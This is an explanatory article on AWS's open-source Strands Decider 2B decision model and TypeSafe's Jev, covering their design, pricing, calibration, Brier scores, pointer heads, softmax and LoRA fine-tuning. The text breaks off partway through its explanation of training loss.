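# Strands Decider: the open-source decision model from Amazon Web Services

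## What AWS released and what a decision model does

Strands Decider 2B is a small open-source AI model that chooses from a set of given answers instead of writing text. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, released it on 1 October 2026. A program sends the model a description of a situation, a question and a list of allowed answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer. Developers call this kind of model a decision model, or a System One model. The second name comes from psychology, where "System 1" means fast, automatic judgement.

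The "2B" stands for two billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. Qatar Living's *Amazon launches open-source AI model designed to make fast decisions* (2026) gives a more exact figure of about 1.9 billion. At two bytes per parameter, a common storage format, the model takes up roughly 3.8 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop. AWS says it runs on Macs with Apple chips and on ordinary processors without a graphics card. Wheatley's *AWS debuts Strands Decider 2B, a first lightweight decision model* (2026) reports that developers can run it on their laptops or in a public cloud. AWS's announcement, Nonato de Paula's *Introducing Strands Decider 2B* (2026), describes the model as "optimized for fast experimentation, local development, and innovation".

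Strands Decider came from Strands Labs, an AWS organisation on GitHub, the site where programmers publish code. The Strands Agents blog describes the organisation's purpose as hands-on access to experimental approaches to AI agents. An agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps, usually by calling tools such as a database search or a weather service.

Strands Agents is AWS's open-source toolkit for building such software. It dates to a preview in May 2025, according to Strands Agents. A developer supplies a model, a set of tools and a prompt. As the Strands Agents launch post describes, the toolkit then sends the model the prompt and the tool descriptions, runs whatever tool the model selects, feeds back the result, and repeats this loop until the task is done. AWS has added Strands Decider 2B to this family, along with Strands Box, a sandbox for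 controlling what agents execute. InfoQ's *AWS Introduces Strands Decider 2B and Strands Box for AI Agent Development* (2026) covers both.

### How open the model is

"Open source" can mean several things for an AI model, because a company may publish the code that runs it, the trained weights, the training data or the training method without publishing the rest.

The code for the October model is public. In *Strands Decider* (2026), Marc Brooker, the AWS engineer who developed the first version, links to the model's repository under Strands Labs on GitHub. Brooker also refers readers to the repository's introductory file for details of the final design, so at least part of the recipe is public too. The weights are on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to DoNews' *亚马逊开源Strands Decider 2B决策模型* (2026), a short Chinese news item with a notice saying an AI model wrote it.

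The licence for Strands Decider 2B, the October model, is less clear. AWS releases its Strands Agents toolkit under the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the required notices. AWS used the same licence for the second version of Strands Decider, a set of five models on a different base, released on 23 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AWS Ships Strands Decider v2*, reports that AWS published the weights, training data and training scripts for those models, and 杨 (2026), in *亚马逊发布 5 款决策模型，基于谷歌 Gemma 4 打造*, gives the same licence. The terms of that release don't establish the terms of the October one. Strands Decider 2B can fairly be described as having open code and downloadable weights, but anyone who wants to sell a product that contains it, or retrain it from the original data, would first need to check the licence file and the repository's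 contents.

### Why a program pays for text it does not need

An ordinary large language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. In each run, called a forward pass, the network processes the whole input and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply.

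These passes have to happen in sequence because each one needs the token that the previous one produced. But the input tokens are all there from the start, so the network can process them together. A long question with a short answer therefore usually takes much less time than a short question with a long answer.

Generating text one token at a time is necessary for an essay, but most of that work is wasted when a program only needs to know whether a message belongs in queue A, B or C. *Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Roy Gosthipaty and Lysandre, 2026) gives the example of a customer who writes, "I was charged twice for my subscription. I need a refund today." The support system has to work out which team should handle the message, how urgent it is and whether the customer wants a refund. It can ask a language model for the three answers in JSON, a text format of names and values that programs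 can read. Even a compact JSON reply takes about twenty tokens, and so twenty forward passes. Many of those tokens are brackets, quotation marks and field names the program already knew. If the model reasons in writing first, the count can reach the hundreds.

This costs money, since providers of language models usually charge by the token, and it adds latency, the time between sending a request and receiving the answer. If each call takes half a second, an agent that makes forty small choices during a task spends twenty seconds on them, in addition to the time the work itself takes.

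Then the program has to turn the text back into data, and this can fail. The model may put a friendly sentence in front of the JSON, leave out a bracket, or assign the message to a "refunds" queue that the company does not have. The Strands Agents team, which began building agents in early 2023, recalls that even getting models to produce valid JSON reliably was a challenge at the time.

Unreadable replies are less of a problem than they were three years ago, because models have improved and many providers now offer "structured outputs", which force a reply into a format that the developer specifies. Daly, in *Stop asking the reasoning model to decide everything*, points out that regular language-model calls already handle classification and routing, and that a language model with structured outputs can grade a result against a list of criteria. Daly says the remaining problems are cost and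 latency. A developer can reduce both, for instance by asking for a single letter instead of a JSON object. The case for a separate kind of model therefore depends mostly on its speed, its price and how good its probabilities are.

### What comes back instead

*A New Type Of LLM On The Block* (Papp, 2026) describes Jev, the model from the start-up TypeSafe that inspired AWS's, as taking in text and returning only numbers. Strands Decider 2B works the same way. According to *Strands Deciderハンズオン！ イベントメモ*, tsukamoto's notes on a workshop held in Tokyo a week after the release, AWS took a language model and replaced the part that predicts the next word with a part that scores the options in the request. The model therefore produces its answer in one calculation and cannot write sentences.

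A request to Demir (2026), in *BranchOne*, shows what the developer has to supply. BranchOne is a different and smaller decision model, which Necati Demir built independently, but the form of the request is typical. It has three parts:

- The state, which is the text describing the situation: a package has arrived, but the item inside is broken.
- The question: what should happen next?
- The options, each with a short label and a description. Here they are to arrange a replacement, to track a parcel that has not arrived, and to send a receipt for a new purchase.

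The model uses the descriptions to interpret the options, while the labels are only there for the application. The next request can contain a different question with different options, and the same weights will handle it. This is the main difference from a traditional classifier, which is trained to sort inputs into fixed categories. When a company opens a fourth support queue, it normally has to collect examples and retrain a traditional classifier, but with a decision model it adds a line to the request. Qatar Living places the tasks for Strands Decider between those of traditional classification systems and those of full language models. A speaker at the Tokyo workshop said a programmer had described the model as a very flexible "if" statement.

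*One day, one feature* (k33g, 2026) lists three types of question by the names developers use in their code. A "choice" question asks for one option from a list. A "noul" question asks how likely a statement is to be true, which covers anything with a yes-or-no answer. A "score" question asks for a level on a scale. The workshop instructions had participants ask Strands Decider which team should take a customer message (choice), whether it was urgent (noul), and how irritated the customer was (score). They could also ask all three together. When the model runs as a server, ordinary software puts the model's numbers into a JSON reply, so the format does not depend on what the model generates.

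Another exercise from the workshop shows where such a model can fit inside an agent. A user asks an agent for the weather without naming a place. The language model that runs the agent guesses a city and is about to call the weather tool. Just before the call, the program puts two yes-or-no questions to Strands Decider and, based on the answers, stops the call and has the agent ask the user for the location. The language model still writes the agent's replies, while the decision model does one small check for which a second call to a large model might have been too slow or too expensive.

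A fixed list of options prevents invalid answers but not wrong ones. In a choice question, the probabilities of the listed options add up to 1, so if the right answer is missing, the model spreads its probability over the wrong ones. If a customer writes to Demir's imaginary shop to ask about a job, the model will still divide its probability among a replacement, a tracking request and a receipt. Developers can guard against this by adding an option such as "none of these".

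The model also can't explain its choices. Wheatley considers the confidence figures crucial because users have little else to go on. A workshop participant in Tokyo put the same question to Strands Decider in English instead of Japanese and got different numbers. This is only one person's remark, but anyone who plans to use the model in a language other than English would want to test it in that language first.

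### Calibration and the Brier score

Demir observes that a structured result does not guarantee a useful decision. The usefulness of a model that returns probabilities depends on how often its first choice is right and whether its probabilities can be trusted.

Suppose the company has three queues for tickets like the one from the customer who was charged twice. A decision model returns 0.665 for the billing queue, 0.245 for subscriptions and 0.090 for fraud.

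Calibration is how closely probabilities like these match how often the model is right. If the company collects a thousand tickets on which the model gave its first choice a probability of 0.665, about 665 of those choices should prove right. If only 500 do, the model is overconfident, and if 800 do, it is underconfident. A single ticket can't show how well the model is calibrated, because the choice is either right or wrong. Testing calibration therefore takes many decisions with known answers. Testers usually group similar probabilities, such as those between 0.6 and 0.7, and compare each group's average probability with its actual success rate.

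Calibration matters because programs use the model's probabilities to decide when to act. A company might route a ticket automatically when the model's first choice has a probability of 0.9 or more, and pass other tickets to a larger model or a person, which is called escalation. If the automatic decisions have an average stated probability of 0.95 but are right only 70% of the time, about six in every twenty tickets will be misrouted instead of the one the company expected.

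The Brier score turns the quality of a probability forecast into one number. It takes its name from Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. To compute it, give the right option the value 1 and every other option the value 0. Take the gap between each option's stated probability and its value, square the gap, and add up the squares:

Brier score = Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

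Here pᵢ is the stated probability of option i, and yᵢ is 1 if that option is right and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. A model scores 0 if it puts all its probability on the right option and 2 if it puts all of it on a wrong one. The sums for the ticket above are as follows.

| Queue | Stated probability | Squared gap if billing is right | Squared gap if subscriptions is right | Squared gap if fraud is right |
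|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 0.665 | 0.112 | 0.442 | 0.442 |
| Subscriptions | 0.245 | 0.060 | 0.570 | 0.060 |
| Fraud | 0.090 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.828 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.18** | **1.02** | **1.33** |

Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily, because a gap three times as wide adds nine times as much to the score. A bolder model might give the same ticket 0.98 for billing and 0.01 for each of the other queues. If billing is right, it scores almost 0, which is 0.18 better than the cautious model. If subscriptions is right, it scores 1.94, which is 0.92 worse.

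Now suppose that the cautious model's figures are accurate, so that among many tickets like this one 66.5% belong in billing, 24.5% in subscriptions and 9% in fraud. Both models choose billing every time, and both are right on 66.5% of the tickets, so a test of accuracy could not tell them apart. Their average Brier scores are 0.49 for the cautious model and 0.65 for the bold one. This holds in general. If qᵢ is the true frequency of option i, the average score works out as

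Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² + 1 − Σ qᵢ²

The terms after the first sum depend only on how mixed the tickets are, not on the model. The first sum is zero when the stated probabilities equal the true frequencies and positive otherwise. A model therefore can't improve its average score by overstating or understating its confidence.

A perfectly calibrated model can still be useless. Suppose the three queues receive equal numbers of tickets, and a model ignores the text and gives each queue a probability of one third every time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell tickets apart. Its Brier score is 0.67 on every ticket, which does penalise that failure. Because the Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell tickets apart, it helps to see accuracy as well, and Brooker compares candidate designs for Strands Decider on both measures.

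Testers also use different formulas for the Brier scores they publish. Some add up the squared gaps, as here. Others divide that sum by the number of options, which would turn the 0.18 and 1.02 above into 0.06 and 0.34. For yes-or-no questions, many count only the squared gap for "yes". Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same questions and the same formula.

### What "decision" means here

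Strands Decider 2B answers a question by choosing from a list of options, with both the question and the list written by somebody else. It does not weigh up whether to enter a new market or work out a sequence of moves, as the term "decision-making" suggests outside this area of AI. The uses that Qatar Living reports all involve choosing from a list in this way: picking which AI model should handle a task, selecting an agent's next tool, sending a customer's request to the correct team, checking whether a proposed action meets certain requirements, scoring an output, or applying a safety policy.

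Daly suggests dividing the work among four components. Ordinary code handles what the developer knows for certain, and retrieval (looking things up in stored records) handles what the system has learned. A System One model handles the points that need judgement, and a reasoning model handles problems that need to be worked through. The agent still coordinates all four.

Even within a short list, the most probable option is not always the best choice. Suppose that sending a fraud case to the wrong queue costs the company twenty times as much as any other mistake. With the probabilities from the double-charge ticket, sending it to billing has an expected cost of 0.245 × 1 + 0.090 × 20, or about 2.05. Sending it to fraud has an expected cost of 0.665 + 0.245, or 0.91, so fraud is the better choice even though the model ranks it last. The developer has to write that rule into the program, because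 the probabilities don't reflect the cost of each mistake.

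## Jev, the model that AWS followed

On 15 September 2026, sixteen days before AWS released Strands Decider 2B, the San Francisco start-up TypeSafe AI released Jev, a decision model. TypeSafe had worked in secret for two years and announced $40 million in seed funding along with the model. Diogo Almeida, Erik Gafni and Sasha Sheng founded the company in 2024, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), the page for a conference talk by Almeida, the chief executive. AWS had already chosen TypeSafe in 2024 for an accelerator programme that took 80 start-ups from more than 4,700 applicants and offered each up to $1 million in cloud credits.

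At OpenAI, Almeida had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Almeida now argues that RLHF is the wrong training for automation. According to Hahnekamp's (2026) summary in *Quantized AI 26/08*, Almeida said in a talk before the launch that a model trained to please people is not necessarily reliable, and that decisions in an automated process have to be correct whether or not anyone likes them.

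In the launch announcement, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) also argues that a company can't hand a task over to a model that gets it right 95% of the time but gives no sign of when it is wrong. This is a good argument for calibrated probabilities but a weaker one for giving up text, because a language model with trustworthy confidence estimates would meet the same need. Almeida thinks existing language models tend to be overconfident and inconsistent when prompted for such estimates.

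### Several questions in one request

Strands Decider accepts the same three question types as Jev: a choice from a list, a probability for a statement, and a level on a scale. TypeSafe calls the yes-or-no type "noul", which is short for Bernoulli, as Almeida confirmed on the forum Hacker News. The Bernoulli distribution describes an event with two possible outcomes. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) reports the name's origin and explains that the state can be a plain string, a list of strings or a set of named fields, such as a customer record.

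Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) shows a real request recorded on 21 September. A customer complains that a third payout has bounced this week and that two contractors are waiting to be paid by Friday. The program sends the customer's message as the state, with four questions.

| Question | Type | Jev's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which of four teams should handle the ticket? | choice | billing, 0.97 |
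| Does the customer need a reply today? | noul | 0.89 |
| How frustrated is the customer? | score | "frustrated", 0.66; average level 2.34 |
| Is the customer asking for a refund? | noul | 0.07 |

The average level in the third row carries more information than the label. Jev calculates it by multiplying each level by its probability and adding up the results. If the four levels run from 0 (calm) to 3 (angry), "frustrated" contributes 2 × 0.66, or 1.32. The other 1.02 of the average is what "angry" contributes if it has all the remaining probability, 3 × 0.34. So Jev assigned a probability of about one in three to this customer being angry, and a program that stored only the word "frustrated" would lose that information.

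Choice and score answers also come with a confidence value, which, according to AI Engineer, summarises how concentrated the probabilities are. The value is convenient, but because the program already has those probabilities, it isn't separate evidence that the answer is right.

A program can combine several answers in one rule. Copes (2026), in *A deep dive into Jev, TypeSafe's System One model*, imagines a form through which companies offer to sponsor a newsletter. If the probability that a submission is a real sponsorship inquiry is above 0.9 and the product is a developer tool, the program emails the price list. It leaves all other submissions for a person to handle.

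Jev judges each question separately against the same state. According to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, extra questions barely change the response time and don't interfere with how the model judges the others. However, the separate answers don't show how they are related. The probability that the payout customer both needs a reply today and wants a refund is 0.89 times 0.07 only if the two are unrelated, and people who want refunds may well be in more of a hurry. A developer who needs the combined probability can ask about both conditions in a single question.

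### Price and speed

TypeSafe charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output. *What Is Jev?* (Karo, 2026) measured a cost of $0.000126 for a request with four questions, which corresponds to 3,000 input tokens. A five-dollar credit covers about 39,000 such requests.

TypeSafe advertises Jev as 40 to 400 times cheaper than frontier models, the most capable general models on sale. The gap in input price is small between Jev and the cheapest language models. Willison compares Jev with OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano, which costs $0.05 per million input tokens, so Karo's 3,000 tokens would cost $0.00015 before any output. The large multiples come from comparisons with models that cost far more per token and often write out long reasoning as well. Almeida admits that TypeSafe can't prove its price isn't subsidised, but expects the price to fall. aDeM0Ri's *Jev* quoted the same price in late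 November.

TypeSafe's claims about speed need the same care. The company gives a response time of 70 to 500 milliseconds and calls this 40 to 200 times faster than frontier models. Jevals measured a median of 440 to 480 milliseconds, near the slow end of that range. On the payout ticket, Jev took 450 milliseconds, about a third of the 1,380 milliseconds that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash took to answer the same questions in text. TypeSafe also ran most of its published tests from the American West Coast, close to its servers, and customers elsewhere have a longer network delay.

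TypeSafe's own accuracy test covers four business workflows. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) reproduces the results, four of which are below.

| Model | Accuracy | Cost per case | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 74.1% | $0.0836 | 23.3 s |
| Sonnet 5 | 67.8% | $0.1174 | 78.1 s |
| Jev | 67.8% | $0.0004 | 0.4 s |
| Luna | 66.8% | $0.0033 | 12.9 s |

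Jev matches the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet 5 at about a three-hundredth of the cost. Luna, a general model cheaper than Sonnet 5, comes within a point of both and costs about eight times as much as Jev. Jev did worst on invoices, scoring 61.8% against 79.1% for OpenAI's Sol. TypeSafe's staff wrote the workflows, and the reference answers are an average of the answers from two other large language models. Accuracy here therefore means agreement with those two models, which may be wrong.

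### The Jevons argument

Botmonster Tech traces Jev's name to the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal by making steam power worthwhile in more places. TypeSafe is betting that machine judgement will follow the same pattern. Hoeijmakers (2026), in *Jev AI*, makes a similar case from a user's perspective. Classification has been part of machine learning for decades, he argues, and Jev's price may matter more than its capabilities because it makes more tasks worth automating.

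The weak version of this argument is that people ask for more decisions when decisions get cheaper, which is true of most goods. The strong version, Jevons's paradox, also requires total consumption of the underlying resource to rise. If the price of a decision falls a hundredfold, total spending on decisions rises only if their number grows more than a hundredfold.

One of TypeSafe's demonstrations shows where such growth could come from. Jev plays the video game Doom by reading a text description of enemies, health and ammunition and choosing a control about ten times a second. This costs roughly $7 an hour for 36,000 decisions, or about a fiftieth of a cent each. TypeSafe's launch material also compares Jev with a general model that took 8.6 seconds and 1.4 cents for one request. Playing Doom with that model would cost about $500 an hour and every move would come far too late, so nobody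 would have bought these decisions at the old price and speed.

In one customer's case, by contrast, Jev saved money on existing work. Jack & Jill, a recruitment marketplace, scores 6,000 candidates for each open role and passes the best 2,000 to a second model. TypeSafe reported in October that switching the first step from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to Jev cut the cost per thousand candidates from about 76 cents to 9 cents, or from $4.56 to $0.54 per role. The shortlists were about as good as before. In an offline test on 150 roles, Jev's kept 94.6% of the candidates whom hiring managers later asked to meet, and Gemini's kept 93.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Jack & Jill would have to score more than eight times as many candidates to spend as much on this step as it did before.

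Early interest was high. Karo reports that nearly 13% of paying teams on Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that resells access to models, used Jev within 24 hours. On 9 October, eight days after AWS began giving away a similar model, TypeSafe AI's *TypeSafe A raises Series AI* (2026) announced $870 million in new investment at a valuation of $7.5 billion. But developers try new models out of curiosity and investors pay for expected growth, so neither the early use nor the investment shows that lasting demand has grown faster than the price has fallen.

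The recruitment case also resembles a use that Willison had warned about in September, when he hoped that nobody would use Jev to rank job applicants. The model gives a number without a reason, and the number can hide bias. Willison asked Jev whether each city in the San Francisco Bay Area was a "Good city?". Wealthy Cupertino came top, and East Palo Alto, historically one of the area's poorer cities, came last. Checking shortlists against hiring managers' choices would not expose a bias that the managers share. A developer could instead change one detail of an application, such as the name, and see whether the score changes. Willison points out that thousands of such trials cost only a few cents.

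### What TypeSafe discloses

According to Almeida's announcement, Jev combines a new model architecture, a "parallel sampler" that produces all the answers at once, and a training method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions (RLCD). RLCD aims to improve calibration. A method of this kind might, for example, reward low Brier scores.

Botmonster Tech found no published weights for Jev, no scores on public benchmarks and no model card, the document in which developers usually describe how a model was built and tested and what its limits are. Customers can't fine-tune Jev, so they all use the same weights and can adjust only what they send.

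Users could see little of what the model could do, as the later version 1.14 showed. When TypeSafe AI announced it in *Jev*, the company revealed that the previous version, which developers knew as a text model, had always been able to read images. TypeSafe had also deliberately capped the length of requests, because Jev is less reliable on long ones. The company dislikes public benchmarks, but this time it shared some internal measurements and warned that they probably favour its own models. It compared Jev only with open-weight models, to keep its test questions away from other providers. Outsiders had built JevBench, a public benchmark of decision models, within a week of the launch.

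Because of this secrecy, a company that sets its thresholds by testing one version has to test again when TypeSafe withdraws that version. TypeSafe intends to give 60 days' notice for version 1.13 and 30 for version 1.14. A company that uses a model with downloadable weights, such as Strands Decider, can keep the version it tested for as long as it likes.

### What was new

Wheatley notes that decision models had existed for a while before Jev drew attention to them. Their oldest relatives are text classifiers with fixed categories, such as spam filters. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that developers could turn into a classifier by training it further on labelled examples. TypeSafe's home page shows a family tree of language models in which BERT-type models are labelled "low intelligence".

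Other forerunners were more flexible. A reranker accepts new text with every request, but it only scores how relevant each search result is to the query. Since about 2019 developers have also had "zero-shot" classifiers, which accept new labels with each request. They typically estimate whether a text implies a sentence such as "this message is about billing". Accepting any list of options was therefore not new in itself.

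Jev's contribution is that one model can make many kinds of judgement. Willison has used it as a reranker, fetching 100 likely matches with a keyword search, which takes little compute, and having Jev score them. The same model could judge whether each page is out of date or suitable for beginners, without new training, and return the answers in the same form. If TypeSafe's workflow results hold elsewhere, those answers will be about as accurate as a mid-priced language model's.

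A specialised classifier can still be better for a large and stable task. A company with 50,000 correctly labelled tickets could train a classifier on them, but with Jev it could use the tickets only to test the model and set thresholds.

### AWS's objection to parallel answers

Wheatley reports that AWS's team sees structural shortcomings in Jev, including that its parallel output causes problems with complex reasoning. Part of this criticism also applies to Jev's whole class of models.

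Jev is designed to answer several questions without using one answer to inform the next, whereas a language model filling in a JSON form can use its first answer when it writes the second. A decision model could do this too if its software added each answer to the state before the model answered the next question, but this would be somewhat slower.

Models that answer in one calculation, including Strands Decider 2B, do not write out their working. To decide whether a contract allows a customer to leave early, a reasoning model can write down the notice period, work out the last possible date and compare it with today's. A decision model has to get from the contract to the answer in a single run through the network.

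TypeSafe's documentation addresses this limit, though not in reply to AWS. It recommends asking Jev questions that a knowledgeable person could answer in a few seconds, and splitting up any that would take longer. Instead of asking Jev to rate a start-up's pitch, for example, a developer should ask separately about market size, technical feasibility and differentiation, then combine the scores with a formula. Developers should also use code for whatever it does better than Jev. In a TypeSafe example that AI Engineer describes, Jev estimates whether a customer wants a refund, while the program checks eligibility and applies the refund limit. Botmonster Tech reports that, according to TypeSafe's documentation, Jev can't count, compare dates or do arithmetic, so code has to handle those tasks.

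Splitting a question works when the developer knows in advance which factors matter and how to weigh them, but the combined score is not a calibrated probability, so the developer has to test any threshold separately. Splitting works less well when each question depends on the previous answer, because the program must then send its requests one after another. Five requests at Jevals' measured speed take more than two seconds, longer than Gemini needed for the whole payout ticket. If nobody can list the steps beforehand, the program needs a model that can work them out.

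## How Strands Decider 2B was built and how it reaches a decision

Strands Decider 2B began as engineer Marc Brooker's attempt to build something like Jev. Brooker, who had worked on AWS's rented servers, storage and databases before moving to AI agents, admits to being "very much not an expert model developer". Сизов (2026), in *Amazon випускає власний клон Jev, оскільки моделі прийняття рішень заполонили мережу*, reports what Brooker told the news site TechCrunch about the project. Brooker's home-made model briefly ranked first among models of its size on JevBench. Amazon's engineers then refined and released it through Strands Labs.

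Brooker's interest came from talking with AWS customers, whose automated workflows did not always need the abilities of a full language model or justify its price. Many workflow steps only decide what to do next, based on the current state of the process. Brooker thought a fixed set of answers with confidence figures would be more reliable and faster than free text for these steps, and possibly cheaper.

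Brooker published *Small Decisions*, a post about the engineering, on 28 September, thirteen days after TypeSafe released Jev, and AWS released Strands Decider 2B three days later. The final design is version 19 (v19), so if Brooker numbered every attempt, the project averaged more than one a day. It could move this quickly because most of the model already existed. Alibaba's Qwen team had trained the underlying language model, Qwen3.5-2B, and the project replaced its last layer and made small adjustments to the rest.

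### Laying out the request

For the ticket from the customer who was charged twice, the options are billing, subscriptions and fraud. Software joins the state, the question and the options' descriptions into one text, with markers between them, and splits the text into tokens.

The order of the pieces matters because Qwen3.5-2B is a causal model, meaning that its computation for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. With the state first, then the question, then an option, the result at the end of the option can reflect all three. If the options came first, their results couldn't reflect the state or the question.

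A developer can list all the options in a single sequence or give each option its own. In a single sequence, earlier options such as "billing" affect how the network processes later ones such as "fraud", but not the reverse, so shuffling the list can change the answer. Demir's BranchOne, which uses a smaller Qwen model, runs a separate sequence for each option, containing the situation, the question and that option's description. This removes the effect of order but repeats a lot of work. With a situation of 900 tokens, a question of 15 and options of 10 each, three options take 2,775 tokens instead of 945, and fifty take 46,250 instead of 1,415. Software can avoid most of the repetition by storing the results for the situation and question and reusing them for each option.

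Strands Decider 2B seems to score each option independently. Faisal, describing the redesign that AWS released in November, writes that the first version worked this way. If no option's text could influence another's score, "none of these", a fallback that developers often add, would be hard to score because the calculation would not include the other options. A fuller description, such as "a message about something other than payments, subscriptions or fraud", avoids the problem.

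### What the base model computes

Qwen3.5-2B first looks up each token in a table to get a vector, which is a list of numbers. According to Qwen, the table has 248,320 entries and each vector has 2,048 numbers. The vectors then go through 24 layers. Each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into each vector, then processes every vector separately with a small network called a feed-forward network.

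At the bottom of the network, the vector for "charged" depends only on the word. In higher layers it also reflects the words before it, so the vectors at the end of the sequence can carry information about the whole ticket, the question and the option.

The network learned this without labelled tickets, when Qwen trained it to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Good predictions depend on knowing such things as what "charged twice" implies. Brooker's project reuses that ability to produce a different output.

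The project removed the model's head, which predicts the next token by comparing the last vector with one row of weights for each vocabulary entry. With 248,320 entries and 2,048 weights per row, the head has about 509 million weights. Small language models often use the same matrix for the head and the input table, in which case removing the head frees no memory. Removing it doesn't save much calculation either, since nearly all the time saved comes from needing only one forward pass.

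### The pointer head

A traditional classifier would replace the old head with three rows of weights, one for each queue. That takes only 6,144 weights, but each row is tied to a particular queue, so adding a queue requires retraining. A pointer head applies the same weights to every option vector the request produces, so it gives one score per option, however many options there are.

The name comes from pointer networks, a 2015 design that outputs a position in the input instead of a word from a fixed vocabulary. In a typical pointer head, one matrix converts the question's vector into a shorter vector, and a second matrix does the same for each option. An option's score is the dot product of its short vector and the question's, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results.

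Real heads use hundreds of numbers here, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose that the question's short vector is (1, 1).

| Option | Short vector | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | (1.5, 0.5) | 1 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 | 2 |
| Subscriptions | (1, 0) | 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 | 1 |
| Fraud | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 | 0 |

DoNews reports that AWS's pointer head has about 1.04 million parameters. The figure comes from a machine-written item, but it is plausible for this base model. Two matrices of 2,048 by 256 would have 1,048,576 weights, which is 1.04 million when truncated rather than rounded. A small network with 512 internal units that turns each option's vector directly into a score would also fit, with 1,049,088 weights, excluding a few optional extras. The parameter count doesn't show which design AWS uses, though the word "pointer" suggests the first. Either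 way, the new head has about one five-hundredth as many weights as the old one.

### From scores to probabilities

The scores 2, 1 and 0 rank the queues, but they are not probabilities. They can be negative, and they don't add up to 1. A function known as softmax converts them:

pᵢ = e^sᵢ / Σ e^sⱼ

Here sᵢ is the score of option i, e is about 2.718, and the sum runs over all the options. For the ticket, e² is 7.389, e¹ is 2.718 and e⁰ is 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each number by this total gives 0.665 for billing, 0.245 for subscriptions and 0.090 for fraud.

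The exponential is there for a reason. Suppose we want to turn each score into a positive number f(s) and divide by the total. Suppose we also want only the gaps between scores to matter, so that 102, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. Then raising a score by some amount c has to multiply f by the same factor wherever the score started:

f(s + c) / f(s) = the same value for every s

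The only continuous functions that do this are exponentials, e^(as), where a is a constant. Softmax sets a to 1, and training adjusts the scale by making the scores larger or smaller. An option that leads another by one point is therefore always 2.718 times as probable, and an option that leads by two points is 7.389 times as probable.

For a yes-or-no question, the formula reduces to p = 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". For a question about a scale, each level can be an option.

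Softmax also lowers the probabilities of existing options when a new one is added, which can upset a threshold. Suppose the company adds a fourth queue, "changes to a plan", which scores 1. If the options don't influence one another's scores, the first three stay at 2, 1 and 0, but the sum of the exponentials rises to 13.825 and the probability of billing drops from 0.665 to 0.534 for the same ticket. A threshold that worked with three queues may therefore send far more tickets to a person once there are four, especially if the new option overlaps with an old one. The company would need to test its threshold again, even though the model needs no retraining.

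### Fine-tuning with LoRA

A new pointer head starts with random weights, so its first scores are meaningless. The base model also needs some adjustment, because its vectors are suited to predicting words. Tahir (2026), in *Build your own decision model*, makes the same point about a simpler approach, which labels the options with letters and restricts a language model to answering with one of them. Without further training, the probability of "B" mostly reflects how likely that letter is to come next in the text, not how likely option B is to be correct.

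Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, fitted a decision head to the same base model, Qwen3.5-2B. Before training, the model got 1% right on BANKING77, a set of bank customers' messages in 77 categories, where random guessing would get 1.3%. After training, it got 58%. On Unsloth's main set of typed decisions, accuracy rose from 33% to 78%. Unsloth's training recipe differs from AWS's, but the starting scores show that the new head can't use the base model's knowledge until training connects the two.

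DoNews reports that AWS fine-tuned the body of the model with rank-16 LoRA. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a method that Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying vectors by large matrices of weights. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is and adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

In Qwen3.5-2B, many of the matrices that mix information between tokens are 2,048 by 2,048. For a matrix of this size, A is 16 by 2,048 and B is 2,048 by 16. A reduces the input vector to 16 numbers, and B expands them into a correction to the output. The rank, 16, limits how varied the correction can be.

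A full matrix of this size has 4,194,304 weights. The two thin matrices together have 65,536, one sixty-fourth as many. Eighteen of the model's layers each use three full matrices of this size to produce queries, keys and values. Adapting all 54 would mean training 3.5 million weights instead of 226 million. A developer can adapt other matrices too, but the trained weights normally remain a small percentage of the model.

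This greatly reduces the memory that training needs. A common training method uses around 16 bytes for every weight it changes, because it has to track how each weight is changing. Changing all 1.9 billion weights would take about 30 gigabytes, not counting intermediate results. With LoRA, the fixed weights take up 3.8 gigabytes and the 3.5 million trained ones take up less than a tenth of a gigabyte. Unsloth's run on Qwen3.5-2B needed 8 gigabytes in all, which a gaming computer can provide. After training, a developer can add BA to W permanently, so the finished model runs no slower than the original.

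### Loss and calibration

Training needs a loss, a number that gets larger as the model's answers get worse. The usual one for softmax probabilities is cross-entropy:

loss = −ln(probability of the right option)

The ticket's loss is −ln 0.665, or 0.41, if the right answer is billing, 1.41 if it is subscriptions, and 2.41 if it is fraud. The training software calculates how each weight affected the loss and changes the weights slightly to reduce it.

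Training pushes each score in the direction opposite to the slope of the loss, in proportion to the slope's size. The slope with respect to score i is pᵢ − yᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model gives option i, and yᵢ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. If the ticket belongs in billing, training pushes the billing score up in proportion to 0.335 and the other two down in proportion to 0.245 and 0.090.

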